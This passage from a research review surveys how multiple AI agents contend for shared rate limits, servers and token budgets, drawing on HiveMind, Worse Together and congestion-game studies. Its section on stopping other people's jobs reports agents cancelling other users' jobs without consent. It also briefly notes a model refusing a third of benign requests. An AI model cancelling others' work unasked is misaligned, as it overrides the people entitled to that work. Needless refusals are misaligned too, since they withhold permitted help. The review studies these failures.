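If separate clients each follow this rule, their shares also tend to even out. Suppose two clients share a limit of 10 and reach it with 8 and 2 requests in progress. Both halve, to 4 and 1, then grow by the same amount until they reach the limit again at 6.5 and 3.5. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 3, and halves again in each cycle. This doesn't help inside HiveMind, where one controller sets a single limit for all agents.

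Farkiani and colleagues tested a similar rule against a real rate limiter, with up to 100 clients that could not see one another's traffic. Each client halved its sending rate after a refusal and typically raised it by a fifth after a success, so both changes were multiplicative. With 100 clients and 800 requests, the rule produced 90.5% fewer 429 errors than exponential backoff but took 23.1% longer to finish, so it is an improvement only if avoiding refusals matters more than finishing sooner.

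Some software for agents already includes AIMD. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic data, uses it to limit calls to each provider and treats rate-limit errors separately from other failures. *CONCUR* (2026) applies it to whole agents, pausing them between steps so that a model server doesn't run short of cache memory. In both cases the software adjusts the load without any decision by the model.

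### When retries outlast the shortage

Retries can keep a server overloaded long after a burst of calls ends. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, showed this on a real server, a single GPU running a small open model with a capacity of 2.78 calls a second. Scripted calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. The client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and sent the call again, up to three times.

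Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the burst. With retries, clients got no answers to calls they made in the twelve minutes after the burst. Each call became four attempts, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. The server ran at nearly full speed throughout, but it was processing requests from clients that had already disconnected.

Telling the server to cancel abandoned requests did not fix this. Across three models, only 13% to 38% of the later calls got an answer. Each retry joined the back of a queue about 120 seconds long, and on the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, it typically reached the GPU less than half a second before its deadline. Capping retries at 10% of first attempts did restore service, and so did attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call. With the second remedy, every call got an answer, though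 some were late.

Recovery also depended on the size of the burst. After a burst at 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries. A testbed with a real queue can stay jammed after one episode and ruin the next unless the experimenter restarts the server in between, as Zhang and Wang did.

Waiting can also use up a second resource. Kosorin and colleagues studied workflow software that runs tasks in a fixed number of worker slots, where a refused call keeps its slot while it waits to retry. Six customers in three priority classes shared a mock API that accepted 60 requests a second. The lowest-priority customers ran four times as many workflows as the highest-priority ones, took up more of the slots, and got about four times the service. Kosorin and colleagues then added a gate that checks for capacity before sending a call and frees the slot while the call waits. The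 share of requests refused with a 429 error fell from 23.2% to 4.1%, and the priorities worked as intended, but throughput fell by about 10%.

They also tested a limit of 12,000 tokens a second. With 400-token prompts, this allows only 30 requests a second, so a throttle set at 60 requests a second never took effect. About 41% of requests received a 429 (rate-limit) error with or without the throttle.

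### HiveMind's dying agents

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after an incident in April 2026 in which three of eleven Claude Code agents failed. Two lost their connections, and the third got a 502 error, meaning that a server in between received a bad reply. The failures wasted about 135,000 tokens (about 45,000 per agent) and 15 minutes. Agyemang and colleagues write that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but this is a guess from one incident. None of the three failed with a 429, the error for exceeding a rate limit, and all eleven agents used a single network proxy, so Anthropic's rate limit may not have been the cause.

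HiveMind sits between the agents and the provider. It combines a concurrency cap, rate tracking, AIMD, token budgets and priorities, and retries failed requests without passing the error to the agent. Agyemang and colleagues tested it on a mock API with scripted agents that each make a series of calls. In some scenarios the mock API also failed at random.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors per call | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
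|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 11 (modelled on the incident) | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 (with latency spikes) | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Agyemang and colleagues summarise this as failure rates of 72% to 100% under contention, which covers every group of ten or more. However, they programmed the scripted agents to die at the first unrecoverable error, rather than using a model to choose whether to wait, retry or give up. If ten such agents each make more than five calls within a minute, they exceed the limit of 50, and every agent with calls left to make dies.

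In the scenario modelled on the incident, contention may not be needed to explain the failures. At a 13% error rate per call, an agent that makes nine calls and never retries has a 71% chance of failing (1 − 0.87⁹), even if it is alone on the server.

The comparison also favors HiveMind, because real clients usually do retry. OpenAI's official client libraries, for example, retry rate-limit errors automatically. When Agyemang and colleagues switched off HiveMind's retries in the eleven-agent scenario, 63.6% of agents failed. With every feature switched on, none failed, although the same set-up had an 18% failure rate in the main results. They argue that retries by individual agents would all arrive at once and trigger the limit again, but they did not test this.

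The limits were also low compared with today's. Anthropic's standard limits now start at 1,000 requests a minute for older models and 4,000 for newer ones, though new accounts may start lower.

Agyemang and colleagues ran one test with real models, in which ten agents took three turns each on two local servers. No agent failed with or without HiveMind, because the servers queued the requests instead of rejecting them.

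### Simulated delays

Simulators can include realistic delays without the cost of a real service. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* bases its delays on six calls to each of four commercial models, two at each of three answer lengths. It fits the formula

duration = latency + output tokens / speed.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the fitted latency is 0.77 seconds and the speed is 154 tokens a second, so a 768-token answer takes about 5.8 seconds. The simulator then adds random variation. The fit is off by at most about a third of a second on average, but the formula has no term for other traffic, so a crowded provider in the simulation rejects requests but never slows down.

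The simulator is still useful for comparing schedulers under fixed rules. A scheduler that always chose the most reliable model, regardless of limits, averaged 38 refusals per run, while one that planned ahead averaged 1.3. But the simulator and the planner represent the rate limit the same way, which favours the planner.

Other simulators model the server itself, so delays grow with load. *AgentServeSim* (2026) came within 3% of a real server's average latency in a test with 300 requests. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a study of how agents' sessions crowd a server's cache, used a simulator fitted to timing logs from a real server. It reproduced the shape of the performance curve but missed one measurement by 42%. A simulator may therefore show where a slowdown begins but not how severe it gets.

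### Load on a shared machine

When agents share a computer, their tools determine which resource runs out first. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, measured this on a machine with 24 virtual processors and 216 GB of memory. They recorded the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash as it worked through seven benchmarks, then replayed them while running the tools for real. They raised the rate of new requests from 0.5 to 6 per second.

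| Benchmark | Type of task | Increase in average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answering questions from a local document store | 13.1 times |
| TriviaQA | Answering questions from a local document store | 10.2 times |
| BigCodeBench | Writing functions | 6.4 times |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in code repositories | 2.4 times |
| BFCLv4 | Web search | 1.5 times |
| QASC | Web search | 1.04 times |
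| APPS | Solving programming puzzles | None noticeable |

Searching the document store used up the processors at just one request a second. BigCodeBench was limited by the disk, which was already writing about 200 MB a second at the lowest request rate, close to its maximum of 207. Web search spent most of its time waiting for other websites, so its completion time grew little, but its memory use rose 5.8-fold. Limiting only the processor may therefore create no contention for some tasks.

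Faster models can make contention worse. When Choi and colleagues gave SWE-bench's tools two processor cores, the system paused the tools for exceeding their quota in 78% of time slices. When the researchers made the model's responses three times slower, the share fell to 41%, because fewer agents ran their tools at once.

A remedy for one task can harm another. Limiting the number of tools running at once to the number of cores made HotpotQA 3.23 times faster on average but SWE-bench 2.76 times slower.

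Replaying recorded outputs makes these measurements repeatable, since every run contains the same tool calls, but the agents can't react to the load. If an agent's tests take ten times as long as usual, a live model might cancel them, start a second copy or look for whatever is slowing the machine down, but a recording continues with the next command.

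## What agents learn about the resource, and how late

A live agent can react to a shortage only if it sees some sign of it. It nearly always learns whether its own request succeeded, unless its harness hides refusals and retries the requests, as HiveMind does. Depending on the testbed, it may also see how many requests everyone made in the last round, read a status report, or receive messages from other agents. Messages help only if recipients read them. An agent in the token-budget environment of Paliskara and colleagues has to call a tool even to find out who else is active.

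The feedback agents get about the resource is part of the testbed. Two experiments with the same capacity and model can end very differently because the agents learn different things, or learn them at different times.

### Why old information causes swings

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Suppose clients send each request to whichever of two identical servers has the shorter queue, but the queue lengths they see are out of date. When the queues become equal, the clients don't know it yet and keep choosing the one that used to be shorter. By the time they see the change, that queue is much longer than the other, and they all switch.

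Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam, in *Efficiency through disinformation*, calculated the size of these swings. In their model, each server completes one request per unit of time, so two clients per unit choose a server again, using information that is τ units old. If A is the difference between the two queues, then

dA/dt = −2 × sign(A(t − τ)),

where the sign is +1 if the first queue was longer and −1 if it was shorter. The gap keeps widening for τ units after the queues draw level, so it peaks at 2τ, and a full cycle takes 4τ. With a delay of five units, for example, the queues differ by up to ten requests and the cycle takes 20 units.

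The number of clients, N, matters only when the swings are large enough to empty a queue, which happens when 2τ exceeds N. Throughput then falls from 2 requests per unit to 1 + N/(2τ). A hundred clients with a delay τ of 100 units would waste a quarter of the capacity.

Less accurate information can reduce the swings in queue length. If each client has a probability p of getting the wrong answer about which queue is shorter, the swings shrink to 1 − 2p times their original size. But if p is too high, the queues drift at random, and clients can't respond properly when one server slows down.

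Acting on old information can be worse than acting on none. In the simulations of *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017), joining the shortest queue was the best strategy with fresh information, but did worse than choosing at random when updates came only every four seconds. Fresh information can also cause problems if many decision-makers share it. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) describes how separate dispatchers identify the same lightly loaded servers and send all their requests there.

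### Why identical agents move together

Copies of one language model are especially prone to this, because they tend to respond to the same text in the same way. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured the effect in a game described to the agents. Every day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads. If n agents take a road, the trip takes each of them 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each agent sees its own choices and travel times for the last five days, and in three of the four conditions all agents also receive the same daily broadcast. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for 60 days each time.

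| Daily broadcast | Typical share of agents on the busier road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 97% | 95 minutes |

Agents who chose by coin flip would average 60.8 minutes, less than in any of the four conditions.

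With no broadcast, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next day's split was 48 to 2. Private feedback was enough to align them because everyone on the same road had the same experience.

The warning had the opposite effect. Most agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to take the emptier one. When 47 agents share one road, each takes 95.2 minutes, and any one of them could cut that to 26.4 by switching alone. None of the ten groups broke this pattern, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

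Every prompt also told agents to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged this second-guessing. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road, and groups of 20 people who received the warning stayed near an even split. The warning even helped when only some agents received it. When 5 of 20 agents were warned and the rest got yesterday's times, the average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody was warned.

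Letting agents watch one another may not help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small open model played the El Farol game for 20 rounds, with room for seven in the bar. Every agent received a summary of the previous round, and some could also see what particular other agents had done. The group's total payoff tended to fall, though unevenly, as agents saw more of each other's past choices. Agents tended to do the opposite of what they had just seen others do, so those who saw the same thing tended to make the same choice. The study tested only one congestion game with one model.

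The format of the feedback matters as well as its content. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle, where each could move forward, move back or stay. GPT agents gathered in one place in every run when they read the others' positions as a numerical summary, but in no run when they read a histogram. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern at the larger of two step sizes. The agents had no resource to share, but the result is a good reason to publish the exact text of a testbed's status messages with the testbed.

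### Two servers and a report two rounds old

The same team's two-server experiment combines a shortage, a delay and a shared report. Sixteen agents each have one job and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent chooses the larger server, the smaller server or WAIT. If a server gets more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which succeed, and the other agents can try again in the next round. Each agent is prompted to finish its own job before the deadline.

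The smaller server can always complete two jobs a round. The larger one is down for two rounds and then recovers, but the agents read a capacity report that is two rounds old.

| Round | True capacity of the larger server | Capacity in the agents' report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |

The report is therefore wrong about the larger server in every round, although it gives the time of the observation. A well-coordinated group could still finish all 16 jobs by completing two in each of the first two rounds, eight in the third and four in the last.

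Ezaki and colleagues first tested GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with little or no extended reasoning. They varied the instructions, the layout of the report, and whether agents saw the previous round's *request counts* (how many requests each server received, accepted and refused), which made 24 conditions with 12 runs each. They used the same 12 *seeds* (numbers that fix a program's random choices) in every condition, so each run can be compared with runs in the other conditions that had the same lottery settings. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the instructions from luck.

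In a control condition, the larger server never failed. When Luna agents saw the request counts, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups first chose the larger server. The ten that were refused moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then went back to the larger one. With the counts hidden, most refused agents retried the larger server. Every job got done either way, but the average wait was 1.25 rounds with the counts and 0.83 without them.

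The same counts were useful after a failure because they could show that a request to the larger server had succeeded while the capacity report still listed that server's capacity as zero. The table gives the share of jobs that missed the deadline. The *reminder* is 73 words that repeat rules already in the prompt. The *description* is 69 words on how capacity can change: the larger server's capacity may start at zero, can recover once to six and then stays there, while the smaller server's stays at two. The description includes neither the time of the recovery nor an instruction to explore.

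| Model | Report layout | Request counts | Basic prompt | With reminder | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Compact | Shown | 60.9% | 51.6% | 6.8% |
| Luna | Compact | Hidden | 63.5% | 68.2% | 56.3% |
| Luna | Expanded | Shown | 46.9% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Luna | Expanded | Hidden | 58.9% | 61.5% | 15.1% |
| Haiku | Compact | Shown | 20.8% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| Haiku | Compact | Hidden | 62.5% | 63.5% | 24.0% |
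| Haiku | Expanded | Shown | 19.8% | 51.0% | 2.6% |
| Haiku | Expanded | Hidden | 74.0% | 73.4% | 40.1% |

Luna's groups missed 60.9% of deadlines, whereas a group that ignored the larger server altogether could finish eight jobs and miss only 50%. A group that wastes the first round on the broken server and then uses only the smaller one finishes six jobs and misses 62.5%, and most of Luna's groups did roughly this.

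The fall from 60.9% to 6.8% is the largest in the table, and a repeat with new seeds gave almost the same result (62.5% to 7.8%). But the fall depended on agents seeing the counts. When the same compact report hid them, the description lowered Luna's figure only from 63.5% to 56.3%. Knowing that a server might recover is of little use to a group if no agent tries it, or if the others don't learn that it worked.

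### Histories constructed by code

It is hard to tell from a free run why a group missed the recovery. The agents may never have tried the larger server again, or one may have succeeded without the others finding out. Groups also play the earlier rounds differently, so by the third round they face different situations. Ezaki and colleagues solved this by having code make the first moves.

In one such history, the code sends every agent to the smaller server for two rounds. Four jobs finish, and the other 12 agents then choose freely. The larger server is working again, but the report still gives its capacity as zero, and the request counts are hidden. Without the description of recovery, agents never chose the larger server in 1,152 decisions. With that description, agents reading the compact report chose the larger server about 1% of the time. With the expanded report, Luna chose it 58%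 of the time and Haiku 99%.

The expanded report mainly repeats the old capacity figures without adding new ones, labels them as delayed, and gives each server its own observation time. In a separate test, adding only the individual observation times and a matching change to the instructions raised the share choosing the larger server by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. Someone writing a real status page might treat these changes as mere formatting.

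A second history tests what happens after one agent makes the discovery. In the third round, the code sends one agent to the larger server, where it succeeds, and 11 to the smaller one, where two succeed. Nine agents are left for the last round. Half the groups then see a record of the success at the larger server, which is the only difference between the two halves. Among groups that had the description, sharing the record raised the proportion choosing the larger server by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34.1% to 14.1% for Luna and from 29.7% to 18.8% for Haiku.

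This method isolates causes well, but each agent's history shows the code's moves as the agent's own, so agents react to a past they might never have produced. The 12 seeds also provide less variety than in the free runs. All nine agents in all 12 groups of a condition read exactly the same prompt, so the seeds repeat one situation 12 times.

The results also varied between rounds of data collection. Luna agents with the expanded report and no shared record chose the larger server 27%, 51%, 41% and 52% of the time in four collections. After sharing, they chose it at least 98% of the time in every collection. The benefit of sharing therefore ranged from a gain of 1.83 jobs per group to a loss of 0.25.

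### The last round

That stability is a problem because nine agents that all choose the larger server complete only six jobs. A split of seven and two, or six and three, would complete the maximum of eight.

The nine agents can't see one another's choices, and nothing in their prompts distinguishes them, so their best option without coordinating is to randomise. An obvious rule is for each agent to choose the larger server with probability 7/9, so that seven choose it on average.

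| Agents choosing the larger server | Probability | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.4% | 6 |
| 8 | 26.8% | 7 |
| 6 or 7 | 51.0% | 8 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 7 |
| 4 or fewer | 3.0% | 6 or fewer |

The average is 7.37 jobs. The best possible probability, about 0.74, raises this only to 7.40.

Sending everyone to the larger server isn't an equilibrium, because each agent has a 6/9 chance of success there but would be certain to succeed if it alone moved to the smaller server. Yet in all 24 groups of Haiku agents that had the description and the shared record, every agent chose the larger server. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the same final round to five models. After seeing the success, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overused the smaller server, sending it two-thirds of its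 requests, and completed 4.88 jobs.

Agents can all make the same choice without copying one another if identical prompts make each of them almost certain to choose it. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents chose each option in each of 72 final-round conditions, then calculated how many jobs nine agents would complete if they chose independently with those probabilities. The predictions were off by an average of less than 0.03 jobs.

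Even when told that nine agents remained, Haiku chose the larger server every time, and Luna spread out more with one report layout and less with the other. But groups that all chose the larger server lost nothing when six agents remained instead of nine, or when they had one more round before the deadline.

### Giving agents different numbers

If identical prompts cause the crowding, a small difference between prompts might reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's private information without explaining its purpose. To check that the difference between numbers mattered, and not just having a number, they compared groups in which every agent had the same number with groups in which the numbers differed. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often. The table gives the average number of jobs completed by 24 groups in each condition.

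| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For Sol and Gemini, different numbers brought the group close to the best result that independent agents can expect. Sol chose the larger server almost equally often in both conditions with numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came entirely from how those choices were distributed across groups. In an earlier test, Sol never chose the smaller server when given a number below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. A shared number therefore shifts all the agents' choices in the same direction, which explains why groups did worse with a shared number than with none.

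The remedy depends on the model. Luna and Haiku nearly ignored the numbers, and Opus, tested separately, refused a third of the requests that contained one. Explicit rules worked better when they covered every agent. When the prompt sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one, Haiku and Sol obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. When a rule assigned only the agents with low numbers and let the others choose, Luna agents in one test crowded the smaller server and completed 5.25.

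### What a running service adds

Both servers are simulated, and agents have only three choices. The experiment is therefore a controlled study of the feedback channel and leaves out several things agents would face on a running service.

The report in the experiment is always exactly two rounds old, but on a real network information arrives after varying delays or not at all. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, not language models, points out that two such agents may act at the same moment on information from different times. A language model also adds delay. In Metzler and colleagues' model, the time a request spends travelling to the server has the same effect as older information, and the time a language model takes to write its answer should have that effect too. If an agent takes 20 seconds to respond, a status page that was up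 to date when the agent read it is 20 seconds old when the request goes out.

Agents on a running service might see when their own requests are refused or slow, but not how many others are waiting or what they plan to do. Checking the service adds to its load. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the flood of requests came from programs that the agents had set to poll the system 30 times a second.

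A running service has no shared rounds in which faster models wait for slower ones. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer action games, removes such rounds by running the game and each agent separately. The game advances at fixed intervals whether or not the agents have finished reasoning. Timing alone can change the outcome. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, taking turns ended deadlock for three of five models.

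These irregularities could reduce crowding or make it worse. Agents that check a server at different moments see different states, which might spread them out much as different numbers did. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) found that inaccurate information can improve performance by stopping dispatchers from all choosing the same queue. But longer delays make each swing larger, and identical agents that start together may stay roughly synchronized. To tell these effects apart, a testbed needs to log when each agent last read the state of the resource as well as when its request arrived.

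## Agents that share one token budget

Agents that share an account have to decide which work to drop as well as when to send requests. Paliskara and colleagues study that decision in *Worse Together*. In their API-key environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to look after a set of overnight jobs. The jobs share one budget of output tokens, which is too small to cover them all.

### One night on the cluster

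The four-user scenario with 288 million tokens of demand and a budget of 100 million has 92 jobs.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent tests | 72 million | Monday's launch review depends on them |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine tests | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
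| Rosa | A build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

Each job has a planned number of workers, and each worker produces about 2,000 tokens a minute. The jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes and take 15 hours, which is nearly the whole night. Together they have 160 workers and use 320,000 tokens a minute, which is below the cluster's rate limit of 400,000. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. The 90 jobs that belong to Nadia, Viktor and Omar are then about a third done, and none of them finishes.

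A better plan is to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which takes 99 million tokens, and stop the other 47. The unwanted jobs use 210,000 tokens a minute, so an hour's delay in stopping them wastes 12.6 million tokens, enough for seven of Nadia's jobs.

An agent can view every job on a dashboard, change a job's number of workers, cancel or resubmit it, or wait for up to an hour. It can cancel anyone's jobs, and a log records who cancelled what. Cancelling a job doesn't recover the tokens it has already used. Exceeding the rate limit also wastes tokens, because the scheduler then interrupts some of the work, and redoing it uses more tokens.

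### How the score works

The score is the share of the optimum, and the optimum here is the best set of jobs that would fit within both the budget and the rate limit. Each user's jobs earn points under one of three rules, and the user's priority sets a weight that multiplies the points:

- 40 equal jobs earn 0.4 points each, or 16 in total.
- Two stages earn 12 points each, and the second can't start until the first is finished.
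- Ten jobs with diminishing returns earn 2.6 points for the first one finished, 2.0 for the second, and so on down to 0.15, for a total of 10.

Under the third rule, the first five jobs earn 8.15 of the 10 points and use half the tokens, so it makes sense to run only some of Viktor's jobs. The agents never see the points or the weights, so they have to infer priorities from what the users write.

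The optimum doesn't count the tokens that unwanted jobs use before an agent stops them, so even a perfect agent may score slightly below 100%. The point values are somewhat arbitrary, but they have little effect on the comparison between teams and coordinators. When Paliskara and colleagues rescored the episodes with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the number of scenarios in which the coordinator won changed by at most two for each model.

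### Four formations

Most scenarios ran 20 times in each of four formations. In one, the coordinator serves all the users. In a *silent team*, each user has an agent, and the agents can't send messages. A *peer-to-peer team* is the same, except that agents can look up and message one another. The control is a *solo* agent that serves one user who owns all the jobs.

The coordinator receives everyone's priorities in one opening message. A team agent starts with only its own user's request, although it can see all the jobs on the dashboard. The two setups therefore differ in the information agents have as well as in the number of agents.

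Paliskara and colleagues describe the users and settings as simulated. In the API-key environment, the simulation includes the agents' file and command-line tools, the jobs and the clock, and the users mostly follow a script. Reading, thinking and sending messages take no time, while a call that changes a job takes one minute. Only one agent acts at a time, and when an agent waits an hour, the clock moves forward an hour for everyone.

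### Teams against coordinators

The table gives the average share of the optimum for the two Claude models.

| Formation | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The silent teams did little better than a group that never intervenes. Messages helped, but the peer-to-peer teams still achieved less than half of what the coordinators did. The coordinators also did poorly, and Sonnet 5's missed 68% of the available value even though it could see every user's request. Poor teamwork therefore only partly explains why the Sonnet 5 team did badly.

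With the other three models, the coordinator also beat the peer-to-peer team in most of the 25 scenarios: 20 with GPT-5.6-sol, 22 with GPT-5.6-terra and 18 with Qwen3.8-max.

Participation fell as the teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took at least one logged action fell from 66% in peer-to-peer teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Although the larger teams had twelve more agents, the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. Large teams also stopped early. In 96% of episodes with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to do anything in the last third of the night.

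A coordinator manages the whole cluster alone, whereas each active agent in a team of sixteen has been asked by one user to look after only one set of jobs. A few active agents may therefore not be enough. A regression over all the episodes links the lower scores of larger teams to lower participation, later first actions and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. This is only a correlation, and the scenarios also differed between team sizes.

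The simulated clock may be partly responsible. If each of sixteen agents begins by waiting an hour, the night is almost over before the last agent gets its first turn. On a real cluster, all sixteen would wait through the same hour.

Tokens are also scarce in every scenario, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between teams and coordinators comes from the shortage and how much from dividing the work. Dividing work can hurt performance by itself. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes CooperBench, a study in which two coding agents sharing a job did worse than one agent alone, even though they had no common budget to compete for.

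### Stopping other people's jobs

Doing well in the example requires stopping 47 jobs, and an agent can stop them without asking their owners. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled another user's job or cut it to zero workers, without agreement or notice, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 also spread its results more evenly across users, by Jain's index, than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models.

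Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. That isn't surprising, because stopping low-value jobs saves tokens and the score has no penalty for overriding anyone. But the takeovers may not have caused the whole difference, because a more active team might both interfere more and manage its own jobs better.

Consent is also hard to judge in this environment. Omar tells one agent to drop as many jobs as necessary, but the other agents don't see that message. If one of them cancels Omar's jobs without being asked, that counts as a takeover, even though Omar would have accepted it. Claude Sonnet 5 made these judgements from the transcripts, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check them against human ones.

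### Adding a lead

The researchers then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. They told it to commit to a plan within 15 minutes, put the tokens where they would do the most good, and not aim for equal shares.

Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When also told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they use, the teams with a lead even beat the coordinator with four or eight users. Further instructions about releasing unused reserves and deferring to the lead changed the average by less than one point.

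The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair, because the coordinator's instructions end with "Do your best for everyone" and include no warning against equal shares. Some of the benefit may come from the advice rather than from having a lead, and a coordinator given the same advice would be a better comparison. Provider errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's episodes in some of these conditions.

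In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that a lead helped with a different kind of failure. Teams of agents working on software and consulting proposals were less likely than single agents to check for safety problems that affected the whole system, and more likely to ignore such problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, while group chats and mutual criticism did not. Both studies suggest that teams neglect a shared concern when no agent is responsible for it.

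### A queue for test machines

*Worse Together* has a similar shortage in its merge queue, where the scarce resource is time on test machines. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, and a machine called a *runner* tests it before it is merged into the main version. Four users each want an agent to repair a faulty pull request and merge it before a release. In the hardest of three scenarios, one runner is available for 105 minutes, but the four changes need 130 in total. The best plan is to merge three and drop the least important.

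The code and tests are real, but the clock stops while the agents take their turns and then moves forward five minutes. On average across the three scenarios, the teams merged work worth 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators merged 92% and 93%, respectively.

In pairs of merged changes, the teams put the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from a random order. The coordinators did so 97% to 100% of the time.

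Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies. The table gives results for the hardest scenario, as a share of the best plan.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| Same team, with an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
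| Team and lead that know the priorities | 45% | 67% |
| Same team and lead, and the lead first drops the last change | 95% | 96% |

The last four rows each come from only four or five episodes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a lead with no guidance seems to have made things worse. This doesn't contradict the API-key result, because even the simplest lead there had instructions on how to divide the budget. The arrangement that worked for both models combined known priorities with an early decision about what to leave out.

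### Messages that arrive too late

In the other two environments, agents share a calendar or a purchase. In the clinic, 17 to 52 agents book urgent patients into a full calendar, so they have to move routine visits. When the facts about a patient were spread over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In the group orders, 4 to 16 agents share a food cart or a trip booking, and one user makes a special request. All the agents run at once, in real time, and a message reaches an agent only after its current turn ends. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders, the agent that placed the order was acting for the user who made the request or had already been sent a message about it. But the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context and 19% to 36% when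 it wasn't. The researchers then reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which rescued 73% of Opus 5's failures and 62% of Sonnet 5's. Rerunning the orders without the rule rescued 46% and 30%.

This failure depends on timing. In the API-key environment, agents act one at a time and each recipient sees a new message at the start of its next turn, so a message can't arrive while its recipient is placing an order. A testbed that makes agents take turns may miss a problem that is common when agents run simultaneously.

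Paliskara and colleagues are releasing the API-key, clinic and group-order environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios.

### When the tokens are the agent's own

In the API-key example, the 100 million tokens are for running jobs. The agents' own deliberation and messages don't count against any token budget. Opus 5 teams still process about 3.4 billion tokens when each MAMUBench scenario is run once, or 46 million per scenario on average.

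*The agents, they just want to talk* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger snats, describes an experiment in which five GPT-5.6 agents each had a personal allowance of output tokens and could take more from a common pool. Reading did not use up any of this budget. The prompt gave the agents the objective "to live as long as possible" and told them to watch for tasks, but none ever came.

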